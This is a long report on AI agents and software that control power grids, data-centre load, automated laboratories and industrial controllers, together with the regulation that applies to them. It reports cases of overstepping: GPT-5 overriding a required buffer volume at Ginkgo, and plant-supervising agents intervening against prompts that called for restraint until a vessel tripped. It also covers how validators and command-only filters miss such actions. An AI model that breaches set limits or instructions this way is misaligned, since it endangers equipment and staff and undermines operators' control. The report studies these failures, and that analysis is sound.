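Software commonly dispatches batteries directly. Tesla sells Autobidder, a platform that uses machine learning and optimisation to control a battery and trade its output without a trader approving each bid. In a virtual power plant, one operator uses software in the same way to run many small devices, such as home batteries and car chargers, as if they were a single power station.

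California tested this on a large scale on 29 July 2025. More than 100,000 home batteries supplied an average of 535 MW between seven and nine in the evening, according to the consultancy Brattle. That is about 5 kW per home and, in total, as much as a mid-sized gas plant. The companies that manage the batteries sent the instructions to discharge, and households didn't have to do anything.

These systems mostly rely on forecasts and optimisation, and language models have only begun to appear in research. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulated neighbours trading electricity in repeated auctions. Language-model bidders completed more trades at the start than a simple learning algorithm, which traded poorly for about the first 40 days. The language-model bidders also adapted to changes in market conditions without relearning. However,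 sellers took a growing share of the gains at the buyers' expense, and the paper does not explain why.

That study measured trades and money. In a real neighbourhood, the electricity from each trade also has to flow through a local transformer, and a strategy that earns more by selling everything at six o'clock could overload it. A bidder that sees only prices has no reason to avoid this, so the network operator has to put the transformer's limit into the market rules or the inverters.

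### Data centres that change their load

A program that schedules computing jobs affects how much power processors use, because it determines which ones run and how hard they work. It has no connection to breakers or batteries.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports a field trial in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Software from Emerald AI managed a cluster of 256 graphics processors running typical AI jobs. During periods of peak grid demand, it cut the cluster's power use by 25 per cent for three hours while keeping the jobs within agreed performance limits. It did this by slowing or pausing work that could wait, without hardware changes or a battery.

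A cluster of that size draws a few hundred kilowatts at most, so the trial moved less than a tenth of a megawatt. The same 25% cut at a 100 MW site would be 25 MW. The trial shows that software can lower load on request and keep it low, which helps a strained grid. The same control could also harm a grid if a scheduler paused work at many sites at once, or restarted it all as the evening peak arrived.

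On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Virginia switched to backup power together after a series of voltage dips, which the grid's operators had not expected. No AI agent was involved. A lightning arrestor had failed on a 230 kV line. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. There were six dips in 82 seconds, and the grid's protection worked properly throughout.

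Most of the lasting loss of load came from a counting rule. Some data centres' controls count voltage dips and typically switch the data centre to backup power after three within a minute. It then stays on backup until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level.

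Each data centre was sensibly protecting its own equipment, but many sites applied similar rules to the same signal, and this caused the problem without anyone coordinating them.

The loss on 22 July 2026 was two and a half times as large and the biggest of its kind that PJM has recorded. Dominion, the local utility, traced the fault to an overheated connection on another 230 kV line. Its preliminary timeline shows the load dropping in two steps, by about 2,970 MW and then by about 1,100 MW a minute later. Wharton explains that the first drop raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to switch to backup power. PJM quickly reduced generation and restored its balance within nine minutes, well inside the 30-minute limit. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability.

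A scheduler couldn't reproduce either event exactly, because paused processors still draw some power and the cooling keeps running for a while. But both events show that load can disappear faster than people can respond, whatever the cause.

### NERC's rules for large loads

NERC's review of the 2024 event left several questions open, including whether large loads should have to register with NERC. NERC then sent the industry a set of recommendations. The replies showed that companies generally lacked adequate procedures, according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). That document, dated 4 May, is the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026)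 says the alert was issued because large loads were dropping away or oscillating within seconds, leaving "little or no room for real-time responses".

The alert set out seven "essential actions" for the companies that plan and run the grid. These actions are not mandatory and carry no penalties (law firm Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations*, 2026), but recipients had to answer 33 questions about them by 3 August.

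Binding rules for computing loads are now close. On 16 July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to file the first ones by the end of the year. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (FERC, 2026), also requires a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The record loss in Virginia came six days after the order. The first standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. They cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In November, NERC submitted its proposal to FERC and PJM submitted a separate one, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

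The first standards are modest. According to Wharton's August summary, the drafts would require grid companies to set connection requirements for large computing sites and specify the data needed to model them, including how a site responds to a disturbance. A minimum standard for staying connected through a voltage dip, which sites in Virginia failed to do, will probably follow in 2027.

In the definitions of the new categories that PJM (2026) presented in September, a Computational Load Owner owns and maintains a site, and a Computational Load Operator operates it. A company that rents processors there and lets an agent schedule its jobs is neither, even if those jobs account for most of the load. The site's operator could still bind that company by contract or cap how fast the site's power use may change. NERC's review of the 2024 event recommended agreed ramp rates for load that reconnects.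 A cap of that kind, enforced by equipment on the site, would apply whether a person or an agent scheduled the jobs.

### The 15-minute test

NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards contain an older rule that fits software agents surprisingly well. It requires utilities to secure any "BES Cyber Asset" (BES stands for Bulk Electric System), a programmable device whose loss, degradation or misuse would, "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation", harm equipment that the bulk grid relies on. The rule applies even if there is a backup. How strict the requirements are depends on the size and role of the facility, with major control centres in the top category.

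NERC's definition includes the word "misuse", so it can cover a device that works perfectly but carries out a harmful instruction. Under the standard for thermostats, by contrast, a thermostat that obeys a bad command still complies. NERC's definition also applies regardless of the product's purpose, unlike the EU's test for grid software, which depends on whether the software is a "safety component".

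If an agent in a control room can open breakers or change generators' output, the computer that runs it clearly meets the definition. California ISO's overnight outage review probably doesn't, because its reports concern the next day and people act on them later. An alarm assistant is harder to classify. If operators rely on its list and it files a serious overload under routine messages, the grid could be harmed within 15 minutes even though the agent never sent a command. NERC's guidance on the standard counts operators' awareness of the grid's condition among the functions to protect, so a system that only gives advice can also meet the definition. However, the definition applies to devices, and when a model runs on a supplier's machines, it is less clear which device the utility has to secure.

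An agent that switches 100,000 home batteries from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW moves the grid's balance by 1,000 MW, and it could do so in seconds. That physical effect easily meets the test. But US law excludes local distribution equipment from the bulk-power system that NERC's standards protect, and home batteries connect to local lines. The company that controls the batteries does not usually have to register with NERC because of them, so nobody is required to apply the test.

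An agent that schedules computing jobs can also physically affect the grid if it can pause or restart several hundred megawatts of work. Owners and operators of the large sites will be on NERC's register once FERC approves the new categories. But the first standards written for them deal with connection and modelling, and the agent may belong to a tenant rather than to the registered owner or operator.

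The test sorts the three agents sensibly by what they could do, but a rule about who must register then excludes two of them. Extending the register would be simpler than inventing a new test, though it would give firms that have never dealt with NERC thousands of pages of compliance work.

### Many small devices, one controller

Small devices can endanger a grid when many are switched at once, although regulators set size thresholds because a single water heater cannot. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who had taken over internet-connected air conditioners and heaters and switched them together. In a model of the Polish grid from summer 2008, a 1 per cent rise in demand set off a chain of 263 line failures and cut off 86 per cent of the load. The attack required about 210,000 air conditioners, equivalent to one in each of 1.5 per cent of Polish households.

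Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* with a model of a large North American grid that had more than 5,000 nodes and included the protective systems real grids have. Attacks of this kind could still split the grid or force operators' equipment to cut off some customers, but the protections usually prevented a total blackout. This study is more realistic and makes the 2018 result look like a worst case. Both studies assume an intruder, who in the 2018 scenario first had to break into the devices one by one or through their makers. The fleets that now sell power to the grid have a common controller by design, so an agent with access to it does not need to break in.

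NERC's rules add small units together mostly according to how they are wired. Since May 2026, some of its standards have applied to owners and operators of solar, wind and battery plants outside its older definition of the bulk grid, if the units total at least 20 MVA (roughly 20 MW) and connect at 60 kV or more, as Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs* sets out. The units must also deliver their power to a common point, as those in a solar farm do. The rule doesn't add together home batteries spread over a state, because they share only a controller.

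One older provision, in the infrastructure protection standards, does depend on control. It puts automatic load-shedding systems into a stricter category if a common control system can cut off 300 MW or more, because misuse of a system built to save the grid in an emergency would be dangerous. California's home batteries supplied almost twice that amount in the 2025 test, but they are not part of a load-shedding scheme. PJM (2026) reported in July that a NERC drafting team will address how grid operators include small resources, in aggregate, in their studies and real-time monitoring. This would help operators see when a fleet changes its output or consumption, but it would not place any duty on whoever controls the fleet.

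The UK has gone further towards regulating companies that control appliances remotely. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would bring "large load controllers" under its security rules for essential services. These companies can manage 300 MW or more of smart appliances, such as car chargers and heat pumps, wherever the appliances are.

A threshold of this kind works when one company runs the fleet. It is less clear how it would apply to households that each ask their own assistant to charge the car when power is cheap, because no company dispatches the cars and each owner chooses separately. But if a million assistants run on the same model and read the same price feed, they may all start charging in the same minute, much as data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid together because their protection systems were set to disconnect after three voltage disturbances.

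## Laboratories: agents that order and run experiments

Safe limits are harder to write for a laboratory than for a heating system or a power grid, because laboratories exist to try things whose outcome nobody knows yet. Heating systems and power grids do much the same thing every day, so engineers can decide in advance which settings are safe.

A cloud laboratory sells experiments as a remote service. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a policy review, reserves the term for laboratories that carry out detailed commands submitted by subscribers as executable code. The code specifies which liquids to combine, in what amounts, how long to keep them warm and which instrument should measure the result. The laboratory's software turns this code into commands for liquid handlers, incubators and robotic arms, and the customer receives the data through the same interface. Technicians do the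 steps that are too hard to automate or not worth automating, "in as standardized and robot-like a fashion as possible", so a customer's code can direct people as well as machines.

Emerald Cloud Lab, one of these companies, says a customer can process 46,620 samples a year there, compared with 8,880 in a traditional laboratory, but customers cannot easily inspect how the laboratory handled a sample. A person does not have to write the code, so a software agent can move reagents in a building it has no other connection to.

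Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues built Coscientist around GPT-4 (*Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, 2023). It searched the internet and equipment manuals, wrote and ran code, and planned chemistry experiments, including some to optimise a common reaction for joining carbon-based molecules. One of the paper's four authors worked at Emerald. *AutoLabs* reports that Coscientist's planner sent commands to cloud laboratories and liquid handlers, but *Materials science in the era of large language models* points out that people still had to intervene manually to carry out the experiment.

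### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's laboratory

A much larger experiment connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had the model look for a cheaper way to make a protein. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. The ingredients are a DNA template, the contents of broken-up bacteria (the lysate), and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from its brightness.

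In each round, GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 mixtures, four times each, in volumes of 20 microlitres, less than half a drop. A checking program rejected designs that broke its rules, and Ginkgo's software converted the rest into robot commands. The machines dispensed the liquids, generally kept the plates at 30 °C for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the yields, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next round.

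| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | No examples or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, a computer, fuller data, a paper on the best known mixture; better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Same approach as round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

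The six rounds took six months and 480 plates. Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 mixtures for these rounds, about 1,500 more than the sum of the individual rounds. For the whole project, they report more than 580 plates, 36,000 mixtures and almost 150,000 measurements.

GPT-5 decided which reagents went into each well and how much of each, within a fixed list and fixed volumes. Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared the reagents and bought the ones GPT-5 suggested that were commercially available. When the first results varied too much between identical wells, the staff reformulated several stock solutions. GPT-5 had the same degree of control as an agent that changes a setpoint, because it supplied values to a program that people had written.

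The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues had reported. The yield was 27 per cent higher, and the mixture cost about 23 per cent less per litre. GPT-5 was responsible for only part of each change. Lysate and DNA made up over 90 per cent of the cost of Olsen's mixture, and Ginkgo's protocol put the same reduced amounts of both into every well, so most of the saving per litre did not come from the model's designs. The staff's improved DNA and lysate probably helped the yield as well. The comparison also relies on Olsen's published figures rather than a side-by-side run. GPT-5 did find mixtures that produced more protein from less lysate and DNA, which is useful, though OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system.

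The two plates that went wrong are more relevant to safety. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells received more liquid than the specification allowed. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well. The checking program passed both designs and the robots ran them. Smith and colleagues consider two failures in 480 a very good rate, and it is for plates that had already passed a check. The rate excludes the designs the program rejected, and they had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as they needed because they expected some to fail.

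OpenAI describes the check as a test of whether the platform could physically execute a design. Such a test would pass a dangerous mixture as well as a plate of sugar water, as long as the ingredients were in stock and the volumes were right. Ginkgo's list of reagents and its tiny wells kept the danger low in this case.

### Agents at the instruments

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for letting agents operate laboratory and factory equipment. Each device gets a driver, which is software with simple commands such as "read" to get a temperature or "write" to set a new one. The driver produces a file that lists what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces. An agent can reach the device through MCP, type commands, or write a script that runs several instruments without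 further input from the model.

This gives an agent more control than GPT-5 had at Ginkgo. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partner laboratories' accounts by the IT company noze, describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University with a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robotic arm. When the first plate gave a poor result, the agent discarded it, chose a lower range of concentrations, ran a new plate and accepted the outcome without asking anyone. The researchers also deliberately created six faults, such as a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but all six faults concerned the state of the equipment, so the test did not show whether the system would detect that two liquids should not be mixed.

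Genentech, a drug company, found that when bubbles in a protein sample caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Claude continued correctly after the researchers explained the cause. Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, and that the company is still developing protections against misuse.

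The limits in an MHS driver come partly from descriptions that users write in ordinary language, sometimes with an agent interviewing them. The specification was not public at the end of August, so outsiders could not tell whether those limits are independent of the agent.

Anthropic has since opened its own biology laboratory near San Francisco, where Claude will control robots, according to a Reuters story cited in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026).

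### How well models recognise hazards

If the equipment checks only whether an experiment can run, a person or another system has to identify dangerous experiments. Two benchmarks suggest that the model is poorly suited to this.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. The best model answered 86.55 per cent of the text questions correctly. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, the top score was only 67.85 per cent. The small GPT-4o-mini achieved it largely by writing longer lists, and the larger GPT-4o did better when every model had to name the same number of hazards. Models were weakest at foreseeing improper operation, where they averaged 53 per cent, which is worrying for an agent that writes protocols because most of its job is operating the equipment properly.

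Those models are now old. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones on 164 tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The safety score below averages how well a model spots hazards, predicts what they could lead to and plans a safe response. The last column gives the share of moderate- and high-risk tasks whose danger the model rated too low.

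| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score (%) | Danger underrated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5 |

Models' performance dropped far more than people's when they had to answer without a list of options. A laboratory that vets an agent with a multiple-choice test would therefore overestimate the agent's ability.

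The scores probably understate what an agent could do today, since stronger models have replaced all three. They also measure a skill that cloud-laboratory agents only partly need. An agent that sends code from a data centre has to know which chemicals are incompatible, but it doesn't have to recognise a glass beaker from an awkward angle. However, it cannot see a spill unless the laboratory gives it a camera.

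### Accidents and near misses

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, states that self-driving laboratories, which choose and run their own experiments, have reported safety-relevant incidents. It says the causes are usually poorly specified operating conditions, missing sensors or insufficient validation of AI-generated procedures. It also recommends collecting reports of near misses from many laboratories, which share causes with accidents but do no harm.

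Other work describes how such incidents could arise. *PREVENT* (2025) reports that laser-guided mobile robots may not detect a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a puddle. A University of Liverpool group notes in *Chemist Eye* (2025) that fire alarms in these laboratories cannot control the mobile robots, whose lithium batteries are flammable. The group also notes that automated laboratories attract engineers and computer scientists who may never have learned chemical safety.

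Automation also reduces danger. Enclosed liquid handlers and interlocks keep people away from hazardous substances, though *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) cautions that people still set up the machines and often intervene. So far, the failures involving language models that researchers have described in detail are minor: two spoiled plates at Ginkgo and some bubbles at Genentech. As with buildings, worse failures may have gone unpublished.

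### What the rules attach to

US laboratories work under several sets of rules, and an agent fits into each of them differently.

| Rule | What it attaches to | When the customer is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace chemical safety | The site, through the employer | The laboratory's duties stay the same; the agent has none |
| Biosafety committee | A named researcher, the material and the institution | A person still has to register the project, but the committee does not see each instruction |
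| DNA synthesis screening | The material and the buyer | The check on the sequence works as before; the identity check finds whoever holds the account |
| The laboratory's own checks | Whatever the laboratory chooses, such as the customer or the reagents | An agent with a customer's login may look exactly like the customer |

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's laboratory standard, on which Sun and colleagues based their tasks, comes closest to regulating an instruction. It requires employers to keep a written chemical hygiene plan that states which operations need approval in advance. A laboratory could list every protocol written by an agent, but the standard doesn't require this. The standard exists to protect employees, so it is less relevant to a reaction that runs overnight in an empty room.

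Biosafety committees review research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, mainly at institutions funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The researcher in charge describes the project, and the committee decides what containment it needs. One approval can cover thousands of mixtures. If an agent moves the work beyond what the committee approved, the researcher has to report the change but may not have noticed it.

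A US policy introduced last month, on 5 November, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and desktop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. The suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. They succeed a 2024 framework that also tied screening to research funding, and that a May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

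Privately funded buyers fall outside the policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could cover them with existing text. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, one bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, went to a Senate committee in January and would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the American initiative with parallel ones in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

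Sequence screening is the part of this system that works best with agents, because a sequence is equally dangerous whoever orders it. Customer checks work less well. In the GPT-5 experiment, Ginkgo made the DNA template itself and had another company, Genewiz, produce it in bulk. Genewiz's customer was therefore Ginkgo, and checking Ginkgo would have revealed nothing about the model designing the experiments. GPT-5 mostly chose salts, sugars and buffers, which DNA screening doesn't cover.

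Cybersecurity law adds little to the rules for laboratories. US biotechnology has no critical-infrastructure designation of its own, though a proposed bill would direct CISA to strengthen the sector's defences (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*). Laboratories have no counterpart to the electricity rule based on what a misused device could do within 15 minutes.

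### Is the laboratory's own review enough?

The gap between these rules leaves much to the laboratory, and there is a good argument for keeping it that way. The laboratory knows its instruments and stock better than any regulator, and it decides what an agent can order, including which reagents are available. It also has strong reasons to be careful, since a mistake would harm its own staff and equipment first. At Ginkgo, people wrote every protocol and prepared the reagents, and the worst known result of GPT-5's errors was two wasted plates. The model's provider may also refuse dangerous requests under its own terms.

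One argument against relying on this review is the number of experiments to check. In its last round, GPT-5 filled 128 plates with 7,809 different mixtures. A chemist who spent one minute on each mixture would need more than three working weeks, so in practice a program has to do the checking, and the programs described so far check formats, volumes and equipment. Adding human approval also causes delays. At QuEra, a quantum-computing company that tested MHS, Claude often paused to ask before steps it judged slightly risky, and noze reports that some experiments sat idle all night as a result. QuEra's team preferred that to an agent with too little caution, but a laboratory that sells machine time might not.

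Laboratory staff also can't judge the purpose of an order if they don't know it. When a person sends a strange order, the staff can call and ask what it is for. If an agent sent the order, they can call its owner, but the owner may know only that the agent was told to improve a yield.

The laboratory's own review looks sufficient for a service like the one GPT-5 used, with a short list of reagents and protocols written by staff. It looks much weaker where customers submit their own code and materials, because the laboratory has to recognise a hazard that it didn't choose. It is weakest in laboratories that have no outside customers. Carnegie Mellon's team needed about eight hours to write the software that connected its instruments to an agent, which usually takes a supplier several weeks. A research group that does the same orders, runs and reviews its own experiments, and its members may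 be the engineers and computer scientists who, as *Chemist Eye* warns, never learned to work with chemicals.

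## Industrial controllers: language models that write to machines

Factory machines usually have fixed limits, which are hard to write for a research laboratory. A press or a reactor does the same job for years, so engineers can study its hazards and build in guards and interlocks before it first runs. Those protections stay in place when someone later connects a language model, but the model can send far more commands than the engineers expected, including kinds they never anticipated.

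### A spoken order to a spray-coating machine

OPC UA is a standard that lets industrial machines and software from different makers exchange data. A server, often running on the PLC itself, publishes the machine's data as nodes, each with an identifier and a data type. A temperature might be node `ns=4;i=12`, a 16-bit whole number. A client program connected to the server can read a node, watch it for changes or write a new value to it. An owner can require certificates and passwords and make individual nodes read-only. Like most of the possible stops in the heating example, these settings cover only permission and format.

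The language model in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* has three OPC UA tools: one reads a value, one writes a value, and one raises or lowers a value by an amount or a percentage, so that the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. On the demonstrator PLC, five models each carried out 45 to 49 of 50 typed commands correctly. GPT-5 did no better than its smaller versions.

Nine of the 15 wrong results involved a lost minus sign. When told to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 increased it by 10. Qwen3 32B carried out an increase of 20 twice, and GPT-5 nano read "Drop motorspeed 5" as a command to set the speed to 5. These values had the right format, so the server accepted them. GPT-5 mini was also marked wrong for asking the user to confirm a command, although asking is often the best response to an unclear command.

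The team then moved the system to a machine that sprays polymer onto bundles of wire, with a robot arm carrying the applicator. One model transcribes the operator's speech, and a second, with 8 billion parameters, chooses the tools. "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed" becomes two writes. The first raises the application speed by 20 per cent, and the second sets a text variable to "Apply Coating". The PLC matches this text to the name of a stored sequence and sends the job to the robot. The model can therefore start routines and change settings such as the spraying pressure, but people wrote the routines.

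Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) point out in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* that no validator stood between the model and the controller. The machine's designers mention that safety levels or human approvals could be added. The model can read a stored minimum and maximum for each setting, but the designers do not say whether the PLC enforces these limits. They show the machine coating a wire, cleaning its nozzle and coating again, but give no error rate. If the demonstrator's error rate applied here, an operator who gave 50 orders in a shift would see between one and five go wrong.

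### Agents that supervise a process

Few industrial agents have controlled a working machine. *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) cites a survey in which only 9.1 per cent of the reported systems had deployment-oriented evidence. Researchers have mostly used small rigs or simulations to test agents with wider duties.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) gave GPT-3.5 control of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. The model set the power of both heaters to hold their average temperature at a target. Its average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller, the standard feedback method in industry. The model took 34 seconds on average to answer, and sometimes more than a minute. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the model was often working from old readings.

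Checking agents tested whether each proposal would bring the temperature closer to the target and keep the power within the permitted 0 to 0.3 watts. But after a fixed number of rounds, the system applied the best proposal available, even if none had passed. This is harmless with a 0.3-watt heater, but on a reactor the same rule could send a rejected command to the plant.

In *OperAItor*, the same researchers (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) built a much larger test, a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight ordinary controllers, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. An agent can change setpoints and the feed rate, start standby pumps, and request extra measures such as emergency cooling. It can't alter or bypass the interlocks, which read the simulated plant's true state and so keep working when a sensor used for ordinary control is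 wrong.

Without an agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended with the plant stopped. The table shows how many ended that way with an agent, depending on what checked its commands. GPT-5 nano appears twice because it was tested in two setups, one with a decision every five minutes and one with decisions only when something new happened.

| Check on the agent's commands | GPT-5 nano, every five minutes | GPT-5 nano, on new events | Llama 3.2 3B, on new events |
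|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range only | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model, as a judge | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Agents prevented many stops, often by starting the standby pump when the main one failed. Many real plants do this automatically, so comparing the agents with no agent overstates their benefit. Fixed rules helped the weakest model most, although its paperwork for those rules may have guided it towards a usable command. The judge made results worse in two of the three columns. Two other models ended with seven or eight stops whichever check was used. Each figure comes from a single run of each scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The simulation check also used an exact copy of the plant, and the plant's clock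 stopped while the agent generated its response.

A permitted command can still do harm. In one case, a drum that holds condensed liquid was leaking, and the unvalidated agent lowered the drum's level setpoint to a value within the allowed range. The controller then drew liquid out faster, and the plant tripped after about 23 minutes instead of 46.

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) used a standard simulated chemical plant that becomes unstable without control. Agents could change nine setpoints, turn on ready-made control loops, run four approved procedures or shut the plant down. A validator checked the size of each change and simulated the next six hours with and without the change. It vetoed changes that would cause a trip, make one happen sooner or leave too little margin. The simulation used the plant's exact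 state and the disturbance affecting it, information that no real validator would have.

Four model set-ups each supervised 39 runs of 48 hours. The agents tripped in 3 of these 156 runs, while basic control alone tripped in 15 of its 39. Full conventional control and a script of nine rules both did better, with no trips, and full conventional control also made 6 to 14 per cent more product than the agents.

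The agents also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which basic control would have coped without help, although their prompt called for restraint. In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 took five actions in under six hours in response to a disturbance that would have corrected itself. Together, the actions drained a vessel called the stripper until its low-level interlock tripped, seven hours after the last action. Each action had passed the validator, which checked one change at a time over six hours and so missed the slow combined effect of all five.

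The other two trips also came from the stripper's level. Alhazmi says in one place that the validator rejected nothing in the three failed runs, and in another that it vetoed two proposals in one of them. Either way, the validator let through the actions that caused the trips. The main model, Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, completed all 39 runs with or without the validator.

### One command with two right answers

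The checks in these experiments had access to the plant's condition. Many simpler checks read only the command, and Taukoor and colleagues show why that can't be enough.

The same command can require different responses depending on the machine's state. Suppose an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" for a machine with a light curtain, a set of light beams that detects a person reaching in. The command is fine if the beams are clear and the other safety conditions are met. If something interrupts a beam, the machine must stand still, so the right answer is to refuse.

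The proof takes a few lines. Let σ(*c*, *s*) be the right verdict on command *c* when the machine is in state *s*, and let *f*(*c*) be the verdict of a filter that sees only the command. Choose two states for which the right verdicts differ:

σ(*c*, *s*₁) ≠ σ(*c*, *s*₂).

The filter receives the same text both times, so it returns the same *f*(*c*), which is wrong in one of the two states. Adding chance doesn't help. If the filter gives the first right answer with probability *q*, it gives the second with probability 1 − *q*, and the expected number of right answers is

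*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

out of two. If the two verdicts are independent, both are right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than a quarter.

This holds for any model, however capable, because the information it needs is not in its input. It also holds for ordinary software. The range check in *IndustriConnect*'s Modbus adapter, for example, accepts the same numbers whatever the machine is doing. Giving the filter the safety rules doesn't help either, because the rules are the same in both states.

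Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of cases to test models, covering a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair has one command and two machine states that call for opposite answers, and in 12 pairs the states differ in only one value. For example, "Switch the heater on" is right at 40 °C but wrong at 92 °C, and "Open inlet valve for filling" is right when the tank is half full but wrong when it is 96 per cent full.

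The researchers gave four open models the command alone, then with the rules, then with both the rules and the machine's state. They asked each question five times and took the most common answer. A pair counted as correct only if the model allowed the safe case and refused the unsafe one.

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
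| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three successes without state in the prompt look like luck, because the models gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. With state, three models improved, but Llama still refused 94 per cent of all cases. When the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, the best model correctly reversed its answers in 14 pairs, so it was responding to the values and not just to a longer prompt.

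An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden all this. The full test had 50 cases, of which 33 were unsafe. Given only the command, Mistral Small refused everything, which would have stopped the factory, and scored 66 per cent. Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34 per cent. Neither model could tell a safe case from an unsafe one, but a buyer comparing the scores might conclude that Mistral Small is twice as good at safety.

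Taukoor and colleagues also tried two ready-made models that flag harmful text. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depends on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless. Text filters are still useful against requests to bypass a guard, which are recognisable from their wording. Rules without state also help with values that are always out of range: Mistral 7B refused 8 of 35 such commands without the rules and 32 with them.

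The test was small, and the researchers wrote the commands, chose the states and invented most of the rules. Only the filling station's rules came from a real PLC program. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules had defined the right answers. Nobody executed a command on a real or simulated machine. The state information was complete, current and clearly labelled, which isn't always possible in a factory. The models are also far behind the best of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a stronger model would do when given the state. These limits don't affect the proof, but the study can't show how often such commands arise in a working factory.

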